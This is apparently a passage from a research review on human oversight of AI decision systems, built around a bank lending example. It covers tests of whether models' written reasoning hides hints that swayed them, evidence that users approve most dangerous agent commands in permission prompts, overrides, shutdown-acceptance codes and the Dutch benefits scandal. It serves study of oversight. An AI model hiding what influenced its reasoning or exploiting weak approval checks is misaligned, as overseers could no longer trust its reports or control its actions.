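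The problem is harder when a language model makes the recommendation itself and writes out its reasoning, because there is no separate list to compare the reasoning with. Researchers often plant a hint in a question, such as a professor's suggested answer, and when the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three automatic methods to judge the same written reasoning in 10,276 such cases from 12 openly available models. A keyword search counted 74% of cases as faithful. Adding a panel of language models to the search raised this to 83%. A separate language model, meant to count a case only if the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer, counted 70%.

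The gap was largest for hints that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion, where the panel method counted 97% as faithful and the stricter judge 54%. The choice of judge also moved one model from first place to seventh. A model's failure to mention a hint is also ambiguous. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may omit an influential hint because it had limited room to write out its reasoning. According to the same review, training a model to improve on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on others.

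A bank could adapt the hint test by taking some test files and adding a note that a branch manager favours refusal. If the note often changes the system's recommendation but rarely appears among its stated reasons, the bank should not give those reasons to applicants. If the note always appears among the reasons, the bank can be reassured only about notes of this kind.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

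Even a faithful explanation may not help an officer decide better. The largest recent synthesis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combines 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each experiment, separate groups of people did classification tasks with different kinds of support. The results are in standard deviations of people's accuracy.

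| Comparison | Effect on accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's prediction. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations would add less than one point. Even this may be too high, because the effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Feature contributions added 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

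An average effect close to zero can hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and people accept 85% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If explanations raise these figures to 90% and 70%, people make four more correct decisions where the AI is right and four fewer where it is wrong. Their accuracy stays the same even though they now over-rely on the AI more. Haag's synthesis measures only accuracy, so it cannot show whether this happened.

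According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that written explanations supporting the AI's answer caused over-reliance, because people believed plausible text without examining its logic. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites evidence that people without expertise are more prone to this, as well as a study in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was unreliable. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which highlighting only the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning reduced over-reliance. That result is encouraging but slightly odd, since a user who sees only the points they already agree with could remain unaware of a fact they had overlooked.

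Whether an explanation succeeds most plausibly depends on whether it suits the task. In a medical imaging experiment described by Haag, people performed better and with less mental effort when shown why the AI chose its answer than when given more elaborate explanations. In an investment task, similar explanations changed how people weighed information and sometimes made their decisions worse. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) list poor design and cognitive overload among the reasons usually given for why explanations fail. An officer checking income probably gains more from seeing that the model counted a gift as wages than from a chart of 17 contributions, because the officer can check the gift against the bank statement.

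To separate the effect of an explanation from that of the model's recommendation, a bank could show officers the application, then the recommendation, then the explanation, and record their decision at each stage. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used such a design and concluded that different tasks need different kinds of support, and that researchers should measure both whether people recover from the AI's errors and how confident they feel.

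Explanations can also serve purposes other than accuracy. In Verhagen's experiments on morally sensitive decisions, people took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. Applicants also need reasons, regardless of how these affect the officer's accuracy, and whether applicants can use them should be tested with borrowers.

### Simple models or explanations added later

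A bank can avoid much of this trouble by using a model that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin, as summarised by Pratama and Tseng, argues that high-stakes decisions should use such models. Explanations added later can vary between runs, and a dishonest developer can manipulate them. SHAP and LIME explain a model by feeding it altered applications, many of them unrealistic, so a developer could build a model that gives acceptable results on those and different results on real ones.

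Bücker and colleagues argue for complex models on the grounds that simple ones miss patterns, so banks lose money on avoidable defaults or hold larger reserves. They accept that lenders have good reasons to like logistic regression, which adds up a separate effect for each feature. Auditors know how to read it, and staff can trace a refusal to particular features. In their case study, they judged that explanation methods gave complex models interpretability comparable to a traditional scorecard's. But a SHAP chart only estimates how the model's calculation behaved, whereas the points on a scorecard are the calculation itself.

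How much accuracy a lender gives up depends on which models it compares. Pratama and Tseng tested their models on 6,517 applications. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

| Model | AUC | Defaults missed, of 1,422 | Good borrowers rejected, of 5,095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.866 | 473 | 570 |
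| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.940 | 370 | 44 |
| Combination of five models | 0.954 | 364 | 40 |

The random forest was far better than logistic regression, which wrongly rejected 13 times as many good borrowers. The most complex model, a combination of five models, caught only six more defaults than the forest and wrongly rejected only four fewer good borrowers. On these figures, a lender would have good reason to consider the forest but little reason to accept the combination.

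The comparison is not quite fair to simple models, though, because Pratama and Tseng tested a basic logistic regression. Bücker and colleagues describe how an experienced analyst builds a scorecard by dividing each measure into bands, which captures effects that do not follow a straight line. The scorecard still misses complicated interactions between many features, but it can include a few known interactions. The constructed loan score needs only three lines: 40 points off for low income, 60 for a missed payment, and another 20 for having both. An officer could read the reasons directly, with no need to estimate them.

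A readable model makes clear what it calculated, but the bank would still have to decide which reasons to give, including how a refusal letter should treat the extra 20 points. Before accepting a model whose results it can explain only approximately, a lender should at least test that model on the lender's own data against a carefully built scorecard that includes the main interactions.

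## Directability: being able to change what the system does

Suppose a refused applicant learns that a missed payment kept their score below the pass mark, and can prove that the payment arrived on time. They still need someone who can correct the file and run the score again, which requires the system to be directable.

### Seven ways to direct a system

The table uses the bank's income reader and scoring model as examples. It starts with direction people give during normal work and ends with changes to the system itself. The times are rough guesses.

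| Form of direction | Who acts | How fast | What must be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set goals and limits in advance, such as "never record a final income" | Managers and developers | Days or weeks before use | Authority over policy, knowledge of where the system fails, a way to enforce the limit |
| Answer the system's question, such as whether a deposit was wages or a gift | Loan officer | Minutes to a day | A system that asks when it should, and an officer who can find out |
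| Correct an input, such as a misread payslip | Officer or applicant | Minutes, or weeks if the error is in an outside credit file | Access to the input, proof of the right figure, automatic recalculation |
| Override one result | Officer | Before the decision goes out | Authority, time to read the file, grounds for disagreeing |
| Take over the work | Officers | Hours | Staff who are still in practice, and access to the documents |
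| Stop the system | Manager or engineer on call | Seconds to minutes | A control that always works, and a fallback for unfinished applications |
| Change the model or the lending policy | Developers and senior managers | Weeks or months | Evidence from many cases, testing, approval |

People can set goals in more or less detail, which the National Academies committee calls granularity of control. Setting every parameter by hand takes a lot of work. With a "playbook", a person picks a preset routine, such as the one for self-employed applicants, and the system fills in the details. In studies, playbooks reduced workload even in situations their designers had not planned for. People can also give the system only a goal, but the committee warns that they may then know less about what it is doing and be slower to notice that they should step in.

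Correcting an input often does more good than overriding the result. If the system counted a gift as wages, overriding its recommendation leaves the wrong income on file, where it can distort the next decision. An override makes more sense when the inputs are right but the model cannot consider a relevant fact, such as a signed contract for a better job. Neither a correction nor an override changes the model, so if officers override the same kind of refusal every week, someone has to count the overrides and report the pattern to the people who can change it.

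Taking over from an automated system is hard because, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, automation leaves people the difficult cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them. Regular manual work helps people keep their skills, so the bank could have officers assess one application in twenty unaided.

Designers also have to decide whether the person or the system changes the level of automation. Studies comparing the two options have generally found that people perform better, with less effort, when they choose the level themselves. But there are few such studies, and a very busy person may have no time to choose.

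A stop control can itself cause problems. If a manager halts an agent after it has sent fifty refusal letters but before it has recorded them, staff may not know who has received one. The bank should therefore decide beforehand at what points the agent can safely halt and who will deal with the queue.

Policy documents often sort these arrangements into three types. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, describe a human in command, who has ultimate authority over the system; a human in the loop, who takes part in its decisions as it makes them; and a human on the loop, who monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. These labels describe a person's position but not whether that person has the time or knowledge to oversee the system effectively. For example, an officer who has to approve 200 recommendations in a morning is in the loop but may not have time to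 assess each one.

### When the system directs people

A system can direct people gently, by making a suggestion or issuing a warning. It can also stop until someone acts, or take control itself. In US Air Force fighters, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies committee reports that this system has been credited with saving several lives but may make pilots complacent.

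The preconditions are similar to those for people. The system needs information that the person lacks or has overlooked, and it has to raise it early enough for the person to act. If a car alerts its driver at the last second, the driver technically has control but can do little with it. People also need a practical way to refuse bad suggestions and a reason to take good ones seriously.

False alarms can easily remove that reason. Suppose the income reader extracts 1,000 figures, of which 20 are wrong. It flags 18 of the wrong figures and 5% of the 980 correct ones, which adds 49 false alarms. Nearly three in four of the officer's 67 warnings are then false. Although the reader flags 90% of the errors, an officer who has just checked ten correct figures in a row may not look closely at the eleventh. Raising the threshold for a warning would reduce the false alarms but let more errors through,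 so the bank has to set it with the officer's available time in mind.

### Meaningful human control

A loan officer could have the authority to override any result and still sign refusals without understanding them. The concept of meaningful human control is an attempt to describe what such an officer lacks. It comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where people feared that a machine could kill someone without anybody being properly responsible.

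The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain tracking with a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour changes when the relevant reasons change, and not otherwise. If a bank refuses people because they cannot afford the loan, the system's recommendation should change when an applicant's income rises but not when they move to a different postcode. Tracing requires that at least one of the system's designers or users has a proper understanding of both how it works and the moral significance of what it does.

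Tracking does not require anyone to intervene, since a well-designed model could respond to all the right reasons on its own. Putting an override button on every screen would not ensure that a model does so. Directability is therefore a means to meaningful control but does not guarantee it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four properties that designers can work on:

- The system has an explicit domain that covers where it ought to operate as well as where it can. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but ought not to. A bank's model might be able to price loans for people in severe debt, and the bank might still decide that it should not.
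- People and machines have compatible pictures of the task, of their roles and of each other's limits. The paper recommends coactive design, the approach behind interdependence analysis, for working out what these pictures must contain.
- People have both the ability and the authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
- Every effect of the system leads back to identifiable human decisions, and the people who make those decisions know at the time that they are responsible for them.

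The third property is the closest to directability. It borrows a rule from earlier work on human–machine systems:

$$\text{ability} \ge \text{authority} \ge \text{responsibility}$$

Nobody should have authority over something they can't control, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. Being able to control something takes time and tools as well as skill. In one of the paper's two scenarios, a hiring system scores video interviews without explaining the scores. The manager has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off the recommendations, and so has little ability to control the outcome. A loan officer with three minutes per file is in the same position. The bank can fix this by giving the officer more time and information, or by moving the responsibility to whoever set the three-minute limit.

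The properties are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. Researchers from several disciplines arrived at them by brainstorming and illustrated them with two imagined scenarios, but did not test whether systems with all four properties work better. They also accept that the boundaries of the domain will stay blurred and that different people's moral reasons conflict. For example, the bank, the applicant and the regulator may each want the model to track something different.

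People mean different things by control. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, compared 698 discussion threads from two new Reddit forums about AI agents. In a forum for people who run their own agents, control meant permissions, spending limits and ways to undo mistakes. In a forum about Moltbook, a social network where agents post and humans mostly watch, it had more to do with who was really speaking and whether to trust them. The contrast is only suggestive, because a single analyst assigned the themes and the shared statistical model labelled most Moltbook threads as about reliability. But it fits the loan case well, since an officer may want an undo button, while an applicant wants to know that a person with real authority has considered their case.

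### When overrides improve results

Much of the research on directability started from the worry that people would refuse to use good algorithms. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' test scores, using either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. Participants chose the model much more often if they could adjust its forecasts, and they did better as a result, because the model was more accurate than they were. It made little difference whether they could adjust a forecast by 2, 5 or 10 percentile points, which suggests that people wanted some control but were not very concerned about how much.

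This is good evidence that control makes people more willing to use a model, but much weaker evidence that their adjustments improve its forecasts. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) had already examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose planners could change the computer's forecasts. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. A planner who makes a large change probably knows something specific, such as the date of a promotion, whereas a small change may be little more than tinkering.

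Studies of individual decisions have produced less encouraging results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that managers who more often hired against a job test's recommendations made worse hires on average. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking but uninformative events.

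People can also notice when a system has malfunctioned. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a US child welfare office where a technical fault made staff screens show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This was probably because they had other information about the family. An officer who sees only the model's score would have nothing to compare it with.

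Some simple arithmetic helps explain why overrides so often do harm. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no recommendations and is right in a share $a$ of cases. A person overrides a share $w$ of its wrong recommendations and a share $r$ of its right ones. Each override of a wrong recommendation corrects an error, and each override of a right one creates an error. Accuracy therefore rises only if

$$(1-a)\,w > a\,r, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{w}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

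If a model is right 90% of the time, overrides raise accuracy only if the person is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. For example, a bank officer might override 4 of the 10 wrong recommendations and 6 of the 90 right ones. This officer is six times as likely to override a wrong one, which shows real skill, but accuracy still falls from 90% to 88%. With a model that is right only 70% of the time, the same officer would raise accuracy to about 77%. If a bank improves its model, overrides that used to help may therefore start to lower accuracy, even though its officers are no less skilled.

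The calculation weights all errors equally. If a wrong approval costs the bank five times as much as a wrong refusal, an officer who mainly catches wrong approvals could save money while lowering accuracy. The bank also has trouble measuring $w$ and $r$, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### How people direct AI agents

An AI agent's user can approve each action, interrupt the agent when something looks wrong, or redirect it before it starts. The largest body of data on what users do comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

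Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (the agent's work between starting and stopping) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from checking every step to intervening when they see a problem.

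That interpretation is reasonable, but the numbers do not establish it. Someone who approves every step can redirect the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. An agent running without approvals may also do more in each turn, which gives its user more to object to. The data also do not measure how often users interrupted when an interruption was needed.

People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and only 5% were to change the requirements. The agent also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops) and sometimes to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval (11%). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest,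 and more often than people interrupted it. This is encouraging, because users do not have to watch an agent all the time if it asks at the right moment. However, Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should. Anthropic also used its own model to classify the reasons, and most of these results concern software work.

Later data suggest that step-by-step approval works badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. People may read plans more carefully because approving a plan is one decision about the whole job.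 Plans may also need changing more often than individual commands.

The company then ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and in each session it replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

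Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval fails. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Even so, a developer protecting real work might do two or three times better and still approve most of the dangerous commands.

This suggests that the income reader should have the officer approve a plan, such as which months and accounts to examine, before it starts a long job, and then prompt the officer again only before steps that are hard to undo. The officer should also be able to interrupt it at any time.

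### Accepting shutdown

All of this assumes that the system does what people tell it, and some developers now make this an explicit requirement. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

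Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet using its draft code to train models when the draft appeared. The company opened it to public consultation and planned a revised version for late 2026, to guide development from 2027. The draft so far describes only what Microsoft intends, so it is not evidence of how reliably any current Microsoft model stops when told to.

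According to Woollacott, the code's overriding objective is for humans to keep "meaningful control" over AI. A model that accepts shutdown would meet only part of that objective, as philosophers understand "meaningful control". Somebody also has to know when to stop the model, have the authority to do so, and be able to manage without it. A bank that has let its manual lending team go may keep a faulty model running because it has no other way to process applications.

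### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many laws and policies rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that they make matters worse. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, since they defer to bad advice and override good advice. Green argues that the policies nevertheless make it acceptable for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human is supposedly there to correct them. An agency can then avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all, and the person overseeing it gets the blame when something goes wrong.

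Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

The permission-prompt experiment fits Green's first step well, although it concerns coders rather than officials. A company that relied on those prompts as its main safeguard would have a human in the loop for every command but would still miss most of the dangerous ones.

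One could reply that the first step is too sweeping. The child welfare staff noticed wrong scores, and one judge in ten improved on the algorithm. If some people can oversee a system well under some conditions, policies could require those conditions. Sterz and colleagues (2024) propose four in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*: enough power over the system, adequate access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An exhausted officer might lack self-control, and an officer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed might lack the right intentions. This reply is compatible with Green's proposal, since an agency would still have to show that its overseers meet the conditions.

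Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Green's objection but still defend human oversight, provided that overseers are rigorously trained and have the authority to challenge the system. They would match the type of oversight to the risk, with a human in the loop for riskier uses and on the loop for less risky ones. This helps concentrate people's effort, but it doesn't answer Green's objection, because a decision can be very risky and also be one where people are poor at spotting the system's errors. The paper itself cites a warning about "moral crumple zones", in which the human takes the blame for the machine's failure.

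Johann Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are often unreliable and asks how institutions can allow for this. Laux distinguishes oversight that forms part of a decision, such as a loan officer signing each refusal, from oversight that corrects decisions afterwards, such as a reviewer sampling last month's refusals. The distinction is useful because the two jobs fail differently. The officer may stop reading after hundreds of good recommendations, while the reviewer has time to read but can correct a mistake only after the applicant has been refused.

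Green's strongest point still holds despite these replies. A rule that only requires a human to be present gives a bank no reason to find out whether that human catches anything. A better rule would require the bank to measure how many planted errors its officers catch and how often their overrides turn out to be right. If the results were poor, the bank would have to change the arrangement, which could mean giving officers more time per file, showing them fewer prompts, or not using the model for that kind of loan.

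## Requirements at the level of society

A bank can plant errors in individual files to test whether its officers catch them, but this test won't show whether the bank refuses one group of people more often than another without good reason. Officers could find a plausible reason for every refusal and still take part in discrimination, because the evidence of discrimination is often a difference in refusal rates between groups, which appears only across many decisions.

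Suppose an employer's screening model passes 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. A rejected applicant sees only one rejection. US guidance for employers compares the rates, and treats a gap as a possible sign of discrimination ("adverse impact") if the lower rate is less than four-fifths of the higher one and chance is an unlikely explanation. Here the ratio is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, so the gap is large enough. The usual test for chance is

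$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two pass rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of applicants, and $p$ the pass rate for everyone together. A result of at least 1.96 counts as evidence of a real difference. With 100 applicants in each group, $z$ is 2.1, but with 30 in each it is only 1.2. Even someone who had read all 60 files at a small employer could not establish the pattern.

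Peeters and colleagues illustrate the requirements at this level only with journalism. The table lists what each requirement could mean for a whole population of decisions.

| Requirement | For one decision | For a population of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The applicant can see which facts the system used | Outsiders can see who gets which outcome, and how often |
| Predictability | An officer can tell when the system is likely to be wrong | Outsiders can anticipate how outcomes will change as the system learns and spreads |
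| Explainability | The applicant gets the reasons for a refusal | The public gets a justification of the system's purpose and rules |
| Directability | Someone can correct or override the result | Someone can change or stop the system for everybody |

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and recovers any overpayment later. From April 2013 to November 2019, its benefits office, then part of the tax authority, ran a risk classification model every month to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits staff should check. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It gave each new application a risk score between 0 and 1 based on several dozen indicators, including the distance between home and nursery and whether the applicant was Dutch.

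Staff made the final decisions, under very harsh rules. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature was enough for the tax authority to reclaim all the benefits a family had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. If parents labelled as fraudsters had to repay more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and no longer let them repay in instalments. Poorer families often owed more because they had received more in benefits.

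The model was only part of the scandal. The benefits office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare. Of the more than 80,000 people behind these applications, the government has recognised about 5,500 as victims of the scandal. According to Amnesty International's press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud. Most of these parents therefore probably came under suspicion in other ways.

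The office's study also found that staff treated people the model had selected no more harshly than people selected by other means. In a sample of 600 childcare applications selected by the model, 221 applicants had not fully answered a request for documents, and only 71 of them got a reminder, compared with 14 of 197 in the comparison group. The office's own staff collected the data, though two outside professors checked the design and results. The study did not examine whether the model had selected the right people. The findings suggest that the harshness came mainly from the rules, while the model influenced who was exposed to them.

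### Making a pattern visible

A public register of algorithms lists the systems that government bodies use. A useful entry gives the system's purpose, data and likely consequences, and the people responsible for it. The Netherlands now has a register, and Privacy-Web reports that Amnesty wants it to be compulsory for risk profiling. Journalists and researchers can learn from a register that a system exists, but they depend on officials to describe it correctly. In July 2017, the Dutch tax authority told the data protection regulator that it did not use nationality to select childcare applications for extra checks. The director of the benefits office corrected that statement only in April 2019. A register entry written in 2017 might well have contained the same false statement.

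Incident reports come from people who notice harm. They need a date, a description of what happened, and someone with a duty to read them. Nextens, a Dutch tax publication, describes two complaints that led to the regulator's investigation. A childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half the parents it served lost their benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin. The nursery could see a pattern because it dealt with many families, while each parent knew only their own case. But such reports can't show how common a problem is, because nurseries with nothing to complain about don't file them.

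Independent auditors can measure rates for each group if they know every person's outcome and group. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a company that used online games to screen applicants for 156 employers. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test, and the company's own researchers had also found no problem earlier.

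The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. About 11% of the positions they could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Pooling the positions had hidden this. Similarly, a model that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, which leaves a large gap in the audit. An audit of one tool can also miss discrimination elsewhere in the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) therefore followed candidates at a public employment agency through several stages of recruitment.

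Journalists and campaigners can investigate without an organisation's cooperation if they have documents, inside sources or enough affected people willing to talk. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw worked together to investigate the Dutch tax authority's use of second nationalities. According to Fortune (2024), Amnesty found that 90% of the cases opened by a Danish welfare-fraud model based partly on nationality involved no fraud. That figure alone doesn't prove discrimination, because even a fair model may flag mostly innocent people when fraud is rare. It would have to be compared with the figure for random checks, or between people of different nationalities.

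### Systems that shape their own data

Peeters and colleagues point out that AI systems change the society that produces their data, and so change their own later behaviour. Lending is a simple example of this feedback loop, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to show whether they would have repaid.

Suppose a bank lends only to people whose estimated risk of default is below 10%. Its model puts the risk for one group at 20%, when it is really 5%. The bank refuses the whole group, so it never sees the repayments that would expose the mistake. If the model had instead put the risk at 5% for a group whose real risk was 20%, the bank would have lent to them, seen the defaults and corrected the model. The bank can therefore use its lending records to correct errors in an applicant's favour, but not errors that lead it to refuse a whole group.

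The bank could break the loop by lending to 200 randomly chosen members of the refused group. If their true default rate is 5%, about 10 would default, which would suggest a rate of roughly 2% to 8%, below the bank's limit. But if the model is right, about 40 would default. A bank has little reason to run this test alone if its competitors can learn from the result without running it themselves, which is one argument for a regulator to organise it.

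Data can also mislead when the outcome depends on how officials judge a case. In the Dutch case, staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the applications the model selected. The government later accepted that the office had applied the law too strictly, so this rate is not reliable evidence of the model's accuracy. If the office used these decisions as new examples of incorrect applications, the model would have learned to select the people most affected by the strict approach.

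### When several deciders make the same mistake

Predictions about a single system can also miss what happens when many organisations use it. Suppose three deciders each wrongly refuse a suitable person 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same suitable person is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. If all three use the same model and the same pass mark, it is 10%. The table shows the result for 1,000 suitable people who apply to all three.

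| Wrong refusals per person | Independent errors | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 people | 900 people |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 100 |

Each column contains 300 wrong refusals, so an audit of each decider's error rate would find no difference between the two. Even if the three deciders reach a common judgement on only 30% of people and judge the rest independently, about 3.1% of suitable people are refused by all three, 31 times as many as with fully independent errors.

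Researchers call reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture". In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected by the models for all four. If the decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 3%, given the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. Some of the overlap is easy to explain, since pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days and 42 of its models served more than one employer.

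Some of these repeated rejections may have been correct, because the applicants were unsuitable for every job they tried. Bommasani and colleagues compared the data with an experiment that sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, where repeated rejections were about as common as expected by chance. But the applications in that experiment were designed to be equally appealing, so differences in suitability could not cause repeated rejections. The comparison therefore probably overstates how many of the repeated rejections came from using one company's algorithms.

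*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors more directly, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. In a simulation with 20 employers that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if employers had selected applicants at random. This result again reflects both shared errors and correct judgements. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) counts an applicant as excluded if at least nine of ten language models give them less than a 50% chance of a callback, and reports that exclusion rates differ between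 demographic groups.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that a shared algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. If three people compete for two jobs, one gets no job whether or not the two firms rank them identically. If the rankings are random, each person's chance of getting no job is one in three in both cases. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, find in a theoretical model that a shared algorithm gives more applicants their first choice, although employers may hire weaker candidates.

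This is a good reply for jobs, but Hedden and Raghavan accept that it fails if everyone above a fixed score succeeds. Lending is closer to that situation, because a bank can usually approve another good borrower without turning another away. Similarly, there is no fixed limit on how many families a benefits office can accuse of fraud. Shared models also make the feedback loop harder to break. If lenders use different models, one may lend to a group that the others refuse and discover that the group's members repay.

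Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that a single algorithm could make discrimination easier to detect. The pymetrics audit gives this some support, since researchers could examine 156 employers at once using one company's records. However, they needed a data agreement with the company to do so.

### Justifying a system to the public

At the level of society, explainability means giving the public reasons for having the system, for its rules, and for accepting its errors. "Your risk score was higher because you are not Dutch" could accurately explain one decision, but it would not justify the rule.

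In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined one such rule. A foreigner's right to childcare benefit depends on living in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model's indicator only showed whether an applicant was Dutch. The regulator concluded that a less intrusive method was possible, that the office had not shown the indicator to be necessary, and that using it was discriminatory.

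The office had already dropped the indicator in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped the model predict errors. An analysis in 2022 found that another indicator, based on age and citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. A public justification therefore has to cover a system's results as well as its inputs.

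It also has to decide what the system is for. A parliamentary inquiry found that the model was originally meant to find applications likely to contain errors, but officials had confused this with finding fraud. The confusion matters because a parent who has made a mistake needs help with the form, while a fraudster may deserve a penalty.

Technical staff often make such choices by default. For *Analysing and organising human communications for AI fairness assessment* (2024), Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues interviewed 11 people who worked on algorithms in the Dutch public sector. Developers often acted as decision-makers and policy advisers because policymakers were less involved, and citizens had no part at any stage. Eleven interviews are too few to show how common this is, but where it happens, developers can end up making political decisions that they are poorly placed to defend in public,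 such as how many innocent families an office may investigate to catch one fraudster.

### Changing or stopping a system

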